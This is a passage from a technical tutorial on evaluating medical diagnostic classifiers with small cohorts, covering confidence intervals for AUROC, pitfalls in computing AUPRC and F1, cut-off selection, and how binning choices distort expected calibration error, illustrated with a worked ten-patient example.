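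More healthy patients would hardly help. Increasing their number from 45 to 450 would lower the standard error only to 0.069, whereas adding 15 sick patients instead would lower it to 0.055. When a paper reports "AUROC 0.80, n = 465", readers need to know how many patients had the disease. Even a fairly large clinical cohort leaves a wide interval. For a blood marker in acute respiratory distress syndrome, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* planned for an AUROC of 0.75 with about 41 positive and 152 negative patients. The formula gave a standard error of 0.047 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.84.

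Each of these intervals describes only one method. Two methods tested on the same patients can really differ even if their intervals overlap, so checking for a difference requires a paired test.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically around the truth. This assumption fails when the AUROC is near 1, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. For method A on the ten patients, the formula gives a standard error of 0.107 and an interval from 0.71 to 1.13.

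Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, used simulations to test confidence intervals for AUROC. With 40 patients and a true AUROC of 0.9, three ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval built on the logit scale did much better, with coverage at most slightly too high in the small samples and about 95% with 100 or 200 patients. Its coverage dropped a little when there were nine healthy patients for every sick one, and fell to a median of 89% when the sick patients' scores varied less than the healthy patients' scores.

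Kottas and colleagues estimated the standard error from individual patients' data. A reader who has only a published AUROC and the patient counts can use the version in *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a meta-analysis, which starts from the Hanley–McNeil standard error:

$$\log\frac{A}{1-A}\ \pm\ 1.96\times\frac{SE}{A(1-A)}.$$

Converting the two ends back gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.91 for the cohort of 60 and 0.41 to 0.99 for method A. With ten patients, we therefore cannot conclude that A does better than chance.

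The logit interval doesn't exist when the AUROC is exactly 1, a common result in cohorts of twenty. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty. A bootstrap, which recomputes the metric on many random resamples of the patients, fails in the same way because every resample of a perfect ranking is also perfect. The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) switches to Newcombe's method when the AUROC is 1 or there are 50 or fewer patients. The usual alternative, DeLong's method, has very poor coverage in those cases. Newcombe's interval contains every candidate AUROC within 1.96 standard errors of the observed value, where the standard error is computed from the candidate. For a perfect ranking of eight sick and ten healthy patients, the interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.

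Researchers still use the older Hanley–McNeil interval at these sizes. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* reports it for 50 test patients, 12 of whom had malignant tumours. The study acknowledges how little 12 patients can show. Finding 11 of the 12 gives a sensitivity of 91.7%, with an interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

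The bootstrap is a reasonable choice for less extreme AUROCs and also works for AUPRC. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of interval on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. For a typical AUROC, the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled values, reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 patients. The BCa variant did somewhat better in small samples. Coverage failed mostly on imbalanced test sets. If 2 of 20 patients are sick, an ordinary resample contains neither of them 12% of the time, which leaves the metric undefined. Sutariya and Petersen avoid this by resampling sick and healthy patients separately.

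All these methods assume independent observations. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* states that the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty if several lesions come from one patient. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole patients.

### Average precision

The usual way to compute AUPRC is average precision, a metric from information retrieval that *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) compared with AUROC for medical tests:

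$$\text{AP}=\sum_k(R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Here $k$ indexes the cut-offs from the highest probability to the lowest, and $R_k$ and $P_k$ are recall and precision at each one. Without ties, the formula averages the precision at each sick patient's position in the ranked list. Method A has a precision of 1 at patients 1, 2 and 3. It ranks patient 4 sixth, where 4 of 6 flagged patients are sick, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.917. This equals A's AUROC only by coincidence. Method B ranks patient 4 seventh, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.571) / 4 = 0.893.

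The first few patients on the list have a disproportionate effect on average precision. Suppose A had ranked the healthy patient 5 first instead of fourth. The four precisions would be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and average precision would fall from 0.917 to 0.646. AUROC would fall only to 0.792. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) notes that precision has high variance at low recall, where only a handful of patients are above the cut-off. In a small cohort, a mislabelled healthy patient or one odd scan at the top of the list can therefore decide which method has the best AUPRC.

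Unlike AUROC, AUPRC also changes if the healthy patients are treated as the positive class. A's average precision would then be 0.948, while its AUROC would still be 0.917.

### Ties and software

Some programs compute AUPRC by joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and adding up the areas of the trapezoids underneath. Without ties, this makes little difference here (A gets 0.908 instead of 0.917, and B gets 0.884 instead of 0.893), but with ties the error can be large.

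The classifier that gives all ten patients a probability of 0.40 has only one real point on its precision-recall curve, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. Its average precision is 0.40, as it should be. The trapezoid method draws a line to that point from an invented one, with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and gets 0.70. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a constant score gets (1 + prevalence) / 2 under this method. Even at a prevalence of 2%, this useless classifier would have an AUPRC of 0.51.

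In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten popular tools and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. On one task, identifying a type of immune cell, the tools returned six different AUPRCs for the same predictions, from 0.416 to 0.684, although most agreed on AUROC. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on which tool calculated AUPRC. On data from 74 people with ulcerative colitis or no bowel disease, the entry ranked first by some tools was ranked second by others.

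One tool broke ties by the order of the rows in the input file, so re-sorting the patients could change the result. In Python's scikit-learn library, the average precision function is safe, but passing the precision-recall curve to the general area function gives the trapezoid version of AUPRC. Chen and colleagues advise against straight-line interpolation and recommend reporting the tool, its version and the method. When comparing classifiers, the simplest protection is to run the same function on every method's saved predictions. Ties are common after isotonic recalibration and with language models that return rounded probabilities, so the trapezoid rule can inflate AUPRC more for one method than for another.

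### Prevalence and the random baseline

A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 in any cohort. Its AUPRC is near the prevalence, because on average that share of a randomly chosen group of patients has the disease. An AUPRC of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance in a balanced cohort but far above chance if 5% of the patients have the disease.

"Near" needs some care in small cohorts. The expected average precision of a random order is

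$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n+\frac{n_1-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right],\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n,$$

with $n$ patients in total. For the ten-patient cohort this is 0.53, well above the prevalence of 0.40. With 15 sick patients out of 60 it is 0.30 against a prevalence of 0.25, and with 150 out of 600 it is 0.26. The reason is that a sick patient who happens to come first scores a full 1, and nothing at the other end of the list balances this out. André and colleagues mention a known upward bias in average precision as a possible explanation for an odd result. When they averaged it over classes, both the percentile and BCa intervals had poor coverage.

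The effect of prevalence comes from precision. For a method with a given sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged),

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. Suppose both sensitivity and specificity are 0.8. In 1,000 patients the method would flag:

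| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 200 | 150 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |

The method is equally good at recognising sick and healthy patients in every row. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern across whole curves in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with 50%, 10% or 1% positives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed constant across these proportions, while its AUPRC changed drastically.

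### The dispute over class imbalance

Many papers state that AUPRC is the better metric when one class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, for example, argues that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the advice, citing a well-known 2015 paper. The argument is based on a real problem: most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 patients are sick, a method that finds all 10 and flags 50 healthy patients has a false positive rate of about 5%, but its precision is only about 17% because 50 of its 60 alarms are false.

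McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, agree that precision can matter but deny that imbalance is a reason to compare models by AUPRC. Their first theorem writes both metrics as averages over the sick patients' scores $t$:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right].$$

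FPR$(t)$ is the false positive rate with the cut-off at $t$, and the denominator is the share of all patients above that cut-off. For Method B, we count a patient exactly at the cut-off as flagged. The false positive rate is 0 at patients 1, 2 and 3 and 0.5 at patient 4, so AUROC is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. For AUPRC, we multiply the 0.5 by 0.6, the share of patients who are healthy, and divide by 0.7, the share flagged, which gives 1 − 0.429/4 = 0.893. Apart from the fixed prevalence, the two calculations differ only in the division by the share flagged. That share is small at the top of the list, so false positives there lower AUPRC more.

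Their second theorem concerns a single ranking mistake, meaning a healthy patient directly above a sick one. Correcting it by swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, here 1/24 or 0.042. According to the theorem, AUPRC rises more when the mistake is higher up. For average precision the gain is

$$\frac{s}{n_1\,k(k+1)},$$

where $k$ is the healthy patient's rank and $s$ is the number of sick patients down to and including the one in the swap. In a cohort like the ten patients, fixing a mistake at ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.125. Fixing the one at ranks 6 and 7, which turns B's ranking into A's, adds 0.024.

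The second theorem has exceptions. If a list begins with four healthy patients, followed by three sick, one healthy and one sick, correcting the lower mistake adds 0.0139 to AUPRC and correcting the upper one adds 0.0125. This can happen because precision rises further down a list that starts badly. If precision falls steadily down the list, as it does for most useful classifiers, mistakes nearer the top reduce AUPRC more.

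None of this depends on the disease being rare. What matters is how far down the list a hospital intends to act. Consider two rankings of ten patients, with S for sick and H for healthy:

| | H S S S S H H H H H | S S S H H H H S H H |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Average precision | 0.679 | 0.875 |
| Sick patients among the first three | 2 | 3 |
| Patients to flag to find all four sick | 5 | 8 |

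A clinic with three biopsy appointments would want the second ranking, which has the higher AUPRC. A screening programme that must not miss anyone would want the first, so choosing by AUPRC would give it the wrong ranking. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list leads to action, as in choosing drug candidates for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC for screening and for comparing models without a particular use in mind, although the two rankings in this example have the same AUROC. A clinic that knows it has three appointments can count the sick patients among the first three in each ranking.

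Tuning a model for the best AUPRC on data pooled from several hospitals may favour the hospitals with the highest prevalence. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group of patients has a low enough prevalence, and the model is calibrated for it, the correction that raises overall AUPRC the most will almost surely lie within the other group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change with the best AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it also lowered AUROC in the 1% group. The evidence from four real datasets was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the effect grew with the difference in prevalence.

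They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. It criticizes AUPRC for ignoring true negatives, the healthy patients whom a method correctly classifies as negative. The two metrics measure different things, so a low AUPRC beside a high AUROC does not mean that the AUROC overstates performance. I would give the objection about true negatives less weight when a clinic has only a few appointments.

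For readers interested in the highest-ranked patients, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to, say, 0.1 and does not depend on prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too, because the limit is not based on the costs of a decision. Small cohorts add a practical problem, since with 45 healthy patients and a limit of 0.1, the only healthy patients who affect the metric are the four ranked highest.

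### Comparing AUPRC across cohorts

An AUPRC of 0.74 in one cohort and 0.27 in another can come from equally good rankings. The yes-or-no test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 gives exactly these values at 50% and 10% prevalence. Three simple corrections are popular:

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average precision (AP) | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| AP minus prevalence | 0.24 | 0.17 |
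| AP divided by prevalence | 1.48 | 2.66 |
| (AP − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence) | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The three corrections rank the cohorts differently. Richardson and colleagues tested all three in simulations, and none removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve.

A sounder approach is to choose one reference prevalence, ideally that of the clinic where the method will be used, recompute precision at every cut-off from the observed sensitivity and specificity, and calculate average precision from the new values. At a reference prevalence of 10%, the precision at patient 4 falls from 0.667 to 0.25 under method A and from 0.571 to 0.18 under method B, and the average precision becomes 0.81 for A and 0.80 for B. Using the same reference prevalence for every cohort puts their average precisions on the same scale.

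Another option is the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales both axes. Sutariya and Petersen define precision gain as $(P-\pi)/\big((1-\pi)P\big)$ and recall gain by the same formula with recall in place of $P$. Precision gain simplifies to one minus the ratio of the false positive rate to recall, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. Recall gain does, so the area still depends on prevalence to some extent. The area can also be undefined in small samples. Without ties, this happens when the top-ranked patient is sick and the number of sick patients is below the square root of the cohort size, as with 4 sick patients out of 40.

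Recomputing at a shared prevalence does not correct for differences in case mix, which also change AUROC, or for having too few patients. Both methods have a precision of 1 at patients 1, 2 and 3, and they would keep it at any reference prevalence, because none of the six healthy patients ranks that high. But zero false positives among six healthy patients is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to 39%. With that rate and a recall of 0.75, precision at 10% prevalence would be about 0.17.

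## Computing F1 and choosing its cut-off

Unlike AUROC and AUPRC, which cover every possible cut-off, F1 is computed at a single one, so its value depends on how that cut-off was chosen. At a cut-off of 0.5, method A has an F1 of 0 on the ten patients and method B has 0.75. At 0.4, A's F1 rises to 0.857 and B's stays at 0.75.

### Calculating F1 from the counts

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

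$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. A method with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55.

The denominator in the count formula is the number of flagged patients plus the number of sick patients. At a cut-off of 0.5, method B flags four patients, three of them sick, so its F1 is 6 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Method A flags nobody, so its precision is undefined, but the count formula still gives an F1 of 0 / (0 + 4) = 0.

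| Cut-off | F1 of method A | F1 of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| 0.20 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 0.40 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.857 |

Both methods can reach an F1 of 0.857, but at different cut-offs. A ranks cases slightly better than B, so its F1 of zero at a cut-off of 0.5 comes entirely from the level of its probabilities. F1 at a fixed cut-off depends on both ranking and probability level, and a reader who sees only the F1 column can't separate them.

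F1 has no direct meaning in terms of patients, so Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *F∗: an interpretable transformation of the F-measure*, suggest converting it to $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which equals $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$. Method B's F1 of 0.75 becomes 0.60, meaning that B correctly flags three of the five patients who are sick, flagged or both. The conversion never changes the ranking of the methods.

### The score from flagging everyone

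Flagging every patient gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Labelling every patient positive gives an F1 of 0.18 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.40 at 25%, 0.57 in the ten-patient cohort and 0.67 at 50%. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore respectable at 10% prevalence but below this baseline at 50%. The baseline belongs beside every F1 in a table, particularly when the cohorts differ in prevalence.

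In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that if a classifier has learned nothing and gives every case the same probability, flagging every case is the best policy for F1. They saw this when tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. After they tuned the cut-offs for the average F1 across terms, the system attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

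The Lee cohort in Song and colleagues' study has 17 test patients, probably split eight and nine between the two diseases. Flagging all 17 would give an F1 of 0.64 if the positive class has eight patients, or 0.69 if it has nine. The Bayesian network has the best AUROC of the three families in this cohort, but its F1 of 0.615 is below both values. A cut-off that flags everyone is always available, so an F1 below this baseline means that a better cut-off existed.

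### Half the maximum F1

With calibrated probabilities, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 that the method can reach. To see why, suppose a method already flags some patients and the researcher considers flagging one more, whose probability of disease is $p$. On average this adds $2p$ to the numerator of F1. It adds exactly 1 to the denominator, since there is one more flagged patient and the number of sick patients stays the same. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions exceeds its current value, so F1 rises if $2p>F_1$, or

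$$p>\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The researcher should flag patients in order from the highest probability down, stopping when the next patient's probability is below half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues prove this rule for score distributions that are known exactly, so it will hold only roughly in a small cohort.

The cut-off should be half the highest F1 a method can reach, so it should be 0.40 for a method that can reach 0.80 and 0.25 for one that can reach only 0.50. F1 cannot exceed 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 is right only for a perfect classifier.

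Oddly, the rule makes the decision to flag a patient depend on the other patients. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 is worth flagging if that is the highest probability in its batch. If there are many other cases and they all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the cut-off is about 0.33, so the same case is not flagged.

Miscalibration shifts the cut-off that maximises F1. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.335 for a classifier that labels the values expressed in sentences, so the rule predicts a cut-off of about 0.17, but tuning gave 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier's probabilities in that range were too high. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences there expressed the value, which is close to the predicted 0.17.

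### Four sources for a cut-off

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 is scikit-learn's default, and many papers that use it don't report it. Nobody can tune it to favour a method, but it penalises methods that rarely give high probabilities. If the disease is rare, even a well-calibrated method may give very few patients a probability above 0.5.

**Tuning on validation patients.** The researcher finds the best cut-off for each method on patients outside the test set, then applies it unchanged. This removes much of the unfairness towards method A, but the chosen cut-off can be very noisy.

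Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this noise in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people each from the questionnaires of 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. In each study, they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The best cut-off in the full data was 8 points. In the simulated studies, the chosen cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of them.

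**Tuning on the test patients.** The researcher chooses the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on the test patients, then reports that F1. Levis and colleagues also tested this practice, but with sensitivity and specificity instead of F1. It overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people and 1.8 with 1,000. When they fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average error was below one percentage point at every sample size.

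The ten-patient cohort is small enough to calculate exactly how choosing the cut-off affects F1. There are 210 ways to arrange four sick and six healthy patients in a ranked list. If a method ranks them at random and the researcher then picks the best cut-off, the average F1 is 0.65, compared with 0.57 for flagging everyone. About one arrangement in seven reaches an F1 of 0.75 or more, so that is the chance that random ranking would at least match method B's F1 at a cut-off of 0.5.

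Larger cohorts help less when the disease is rare. If a useless classifier happens to rank a sick patient first, flagging only that patient can give a higher F1 than flagging everyone. At a prevalence of 2%, this can happen with up to about 2,500 patients. Lipton and colleagues call the general problem a winner's curse. Choosing the cut-off on the test set also inflates F1 more for some methods than for others, since a method that outputs only a few distinct probabilities has fewer cut-offs to choose from.

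Doctors can set the cut-off by deciding how many unnecessary interventions they would accept to treat one more sick patient. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets one. This cut-off doesn't depend on the test data, so it cannot overfit, and it is the same for every method.

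If the clinical use is known, the last option is best. Otherwise, tuning on validation patients is the fairest way to compare methods, provided the paper reports the cut-offs. At 10%, method A flags all ten patients, which suggests that its probabilities are unsuitable for that decision without recalibration.

### One patient out of fifteen

Suppose a method finds 12 of the 15 sick patients in a cohort of 60 and wrongly flags 5 of the healthy ones. Its F1 is 24 / (17 + 15) = 0.75.

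| Change | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.750 |
| One more sick patient found | 0.788 |
| One more sick patient missed | 0.710 |
| One fewer false positive | 0.774 |
| One more false positive | 0.727 |

Finding one more of the 15 sick patients raises F1 by about 0.04, so two methods that find 11 and 13 of them differ by about 0.08. In the Lee cohort, the difference between the Bayesian network's 0.615 and the ensemble's 0.667 may be a single false positive. If eight of the patients had ulcerative colitis and a method correctly identified four of them, its F1 would be 0.615 with one false positive and 0.667 with none.

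*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* treats the numbers of true and false positives as independent binomial counts. Under a normal approximation to that model, the F1 of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.90. The interval assumes the cut-off was fixed beforehand. If the researcher tuned it on the same patients, even this wide interval is too optimistic.

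### Macro, micro and weighted F1

All the F1 values so far are for the disease class. Papers also report averages that count the healthy class as a second "positive" class. For method B at 0.5, the healthy class has five true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 0.833.

| Version | How to compute it | A at 0.5 | B at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease class | The usual formula | 0 | 0.750 |
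| Macro | Plain average over the two classes | 0.375 | 0.792 |
| Weighted | Average weighted by class size | 0.450 | 0.800 |
| Micro | Add up the counts for both classes, then apply the formula | 0.600 | 0.800 |

Method A finds none of the sick patients and still gets an F1 of up to 0.60. At a prevalence of 5%, flagging nobody would give a weighted F1 of 0.93. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, micro F1 equals accuracy, as Opitz (2024) proves more generally in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can fall when a method gets one more case right.

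"Macro F1" has two meanings. Some researchers average the F1 values of the classes, while others average precision and recall separately across the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For method A at a cut-off of 0.4, the first formula gives 0.890 and the second 0.901. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the gap can be as large as 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

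By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns F1 for the class labelled 1, so if a dataset codes the disease as 0, the function returns the F1 for healthy patients without a warning. If a fold contains no sick patients and the method correctly flags nobody, the function returns 0 with a warning. A high F1 reported at low prevalence, with no mention of which version was used, is quite possibly the weighted F1.

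### Objections to F1 in medicine

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first is that a measure should be best, on average, when the predicted probabilities are correct. The second is that it should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the consequences of wrong decisions.

Like AUPRC, F1 does not count true negatives. If the ten-patient cohort gained 1,000 healthy people, all correctly left unflagged, method B's specificity would rise from 0.83 to 0.999, but its F1 would stay at 0.75. Hand and colleagues consider this acceptable in document search, where the number of irrelevant pages left out is unimportant. In diagnosis, true negatives can matter because a correct negative result may spare a healthy person a biopsy.

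The more serious objection is that F1 fixes the trade-off between missed patients and false alarms without clinical input. With calibrated probabilities and a best F1 of 0.80, the cut-off that maximises F1 is 0.40, which means accepting 1.5 false positives per additional true positive. With a best F1 of 0.40, the cut-off is 0.20, which means accepting four. The harm of an unnecessary biopsy is the same in both cases, so there is no clinical reason for the difference.

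At the 10% cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of 460 with benign ones, for an F1 of 0.82. The best F1 over all cut-offs is therefore at least 0.82, and after perfect calibration the cut-off that achieves it would be at least 41%. Maximising F1 would then mean choosing a cut-off above the 5% to 40% range that clinicians from several countries had suggested. Recalibration made ADNEX's probabilities more accurate and increased the number of cancers detected at the 10% cut-off, but it lowered F1 because more women with benign tumours also crossed the cut-off.

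Assel and Vickers (2025) show the same conflict in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently with their clinical utility*. They imagine four tests for a cancer with a prevalence of 20%, and doctors who would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one case. Per 10,000 patients, the tests would lead to these results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers missed | F1 |
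|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 800 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 20 | 0.48 |

The first test has a much higher F1. The last one needs 4,220 more biopsies but finds 780 more cancers, or about 5.4 extra biopsies per extra cancer, which these doctors would gladly accept. Vickers also co-wrote the review by Van Calster and colleagues and helped develop net benefit, the measure both papers recommend instead, which weighs benefits against harms. The two critiques are therefore not fully independent, but the arithmetic is correct and easy to check.

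The $F_\beta$ score is a possible remedy because it gives recall more weight when $\beta$ is above 1. In Assel and Vickers's example, if doctors accept at most ten biopsies per cancer, $\beta=3$ ranks the four tests correctly at 20% prevalence but not at 12.5%. Someone comparing several cohorts would need a different $\beta$ for each. Few researchers try this; a PubMed search found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

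There are still understandable reasons to report F1. Unlike AUROC, it evaluates yes-or-no decisions, and unlike accuracy, it doesn't reward a classifier for flagging nobody when the disease is rare. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning*, which covers genetics and genomics, also notes that F1 conveniently combines precision and recall in one number. Convention surely plays a part too, since readers from machine learning expect to see F1 and want to compare it with earlier papers. Lipton and colleagues accept that choosing the best classifier sometimes requires a single number, but they consider separate values for precision and recall more informative. Printing the four counts for each method at the stated cut-off takes little more space than F1 and lets readers calculate every version of it.

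## Measuring calibration error when bins hold only a few patients

Method A's F1 was zero at a cut-off of 0.5 because its probabilities for the sick patients were too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this kind of fault without a cut-off, but in a cohort of fifty patients it would often be 0.1 or more even if every probability were correct.

Calibration matters because doctors act on the probabilities. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million British patients. The scores had almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated score.

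### Computing ECE for the ten patients

To compute ECE, the researcher sorts patients into $K$ bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar y_k-\bar p_k\big|,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ patients, $\bar p_k$ is their average predicted probability and $\bar y_k$ is the share who are sick. Here are the ten patients in five bins of equal width, with each bin including its lower edge. Empty bins contribute nothing.

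| Method | Bin | Patients | Average prediction | Share sick | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.274 | 0.143 | 0.092 |
| A | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.460 | 1.000 | 0.162 |
| B | 0 to 0.2 | 3 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.254 for A and 0.108 for B. Other bins give very different numbers for the same predictions:

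| Bins | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|
| Two of equal width | 0.070 | 0.002 |
| Five of equal width, lower edge included | 0.254 | 0.108 |
| Five of equal width, upper edge included | 0.254 | 0.232 |
| Five with two patients each | 0.260 | 0.198 |
| One per patient | 0.394 | 0.278 |

B's ECE more than doubles when the bins include their upper edge instead of their lower one, because three of its probabilities (0.20, 0.60 and 0.80) lie exactly on an edge. Very few papers mention which edge they include. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) includes the upper edge. Either convention is fine if every method uses the same one. The choice matters most for methods that return rounded probabilities.

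### Confidence, classes and squared gaps

Many machine learning papers instead bin the method's confidence in whichever class it predicts and compare it with the share of correct predictions. A method that gives a patient a 10% probability of disease has 90% confidence in its prediction of no disease. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 metrics, calls this the most common form of calibration. With the same five bins, binning by confidence leaves A's ECE at 0.254 but lowers B's from 0.108 to 0.052.

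The confidence version of ECE can miss serious errors because it puts patients with low and high predicted risk into the same bin. Suppose a method gives half the patients a risk of 10% and the other half 90%, while their true risks are 20% and 100%. It underestimates everyone's risk by ten percentage points. Its confidence is 90% for every patient, and it is right for 80% of the first half and 100% of the second, or 90% overall, so its confidence ECE is zero, while the ECE of its disease probabilities is 0.10. For a diagnosis, the disease probability is the better choice, and a paper should state which one it used.

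Calibration error can also be concentrated in one class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical condition classifiers, reports calibration error separately for the positive and negative classes. Error was substantially higher for the positive class at every number of bins tried, while the overall ECE changed only moderately.

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, so that large gaps count for more. With the first set of five bins, this gives 0.100 for A and 0.013 for B. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) uses this average directly, while *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) takes its square root, which gives 0.316 for A and 0.113 for B. Both papers use the name ECE for the result, so two papers' values may not be comparable even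 when their bins are the same.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated method

An absolute gap cannot be negative, so chance differences between the bins add up instead of cancelling. Take a perfectly calibrated method, fifty patients with risks close to 0.5, and ten bins of five. The number of sick patients in a bin then follows the same odds as five coin tosses:

| Sick patients in the bin | Probability | Gap |
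|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.3 |
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 0.5 |

The average gap is (20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 32 = 0.19. All ten bins have the same expected gap, so 0.19 is also the expected ECE, although the method's true calibration error is zero. With 100 patients per bin it would be about 0.04. For $m$ patients with a risk near $p$, a good approximation to the expected gap is

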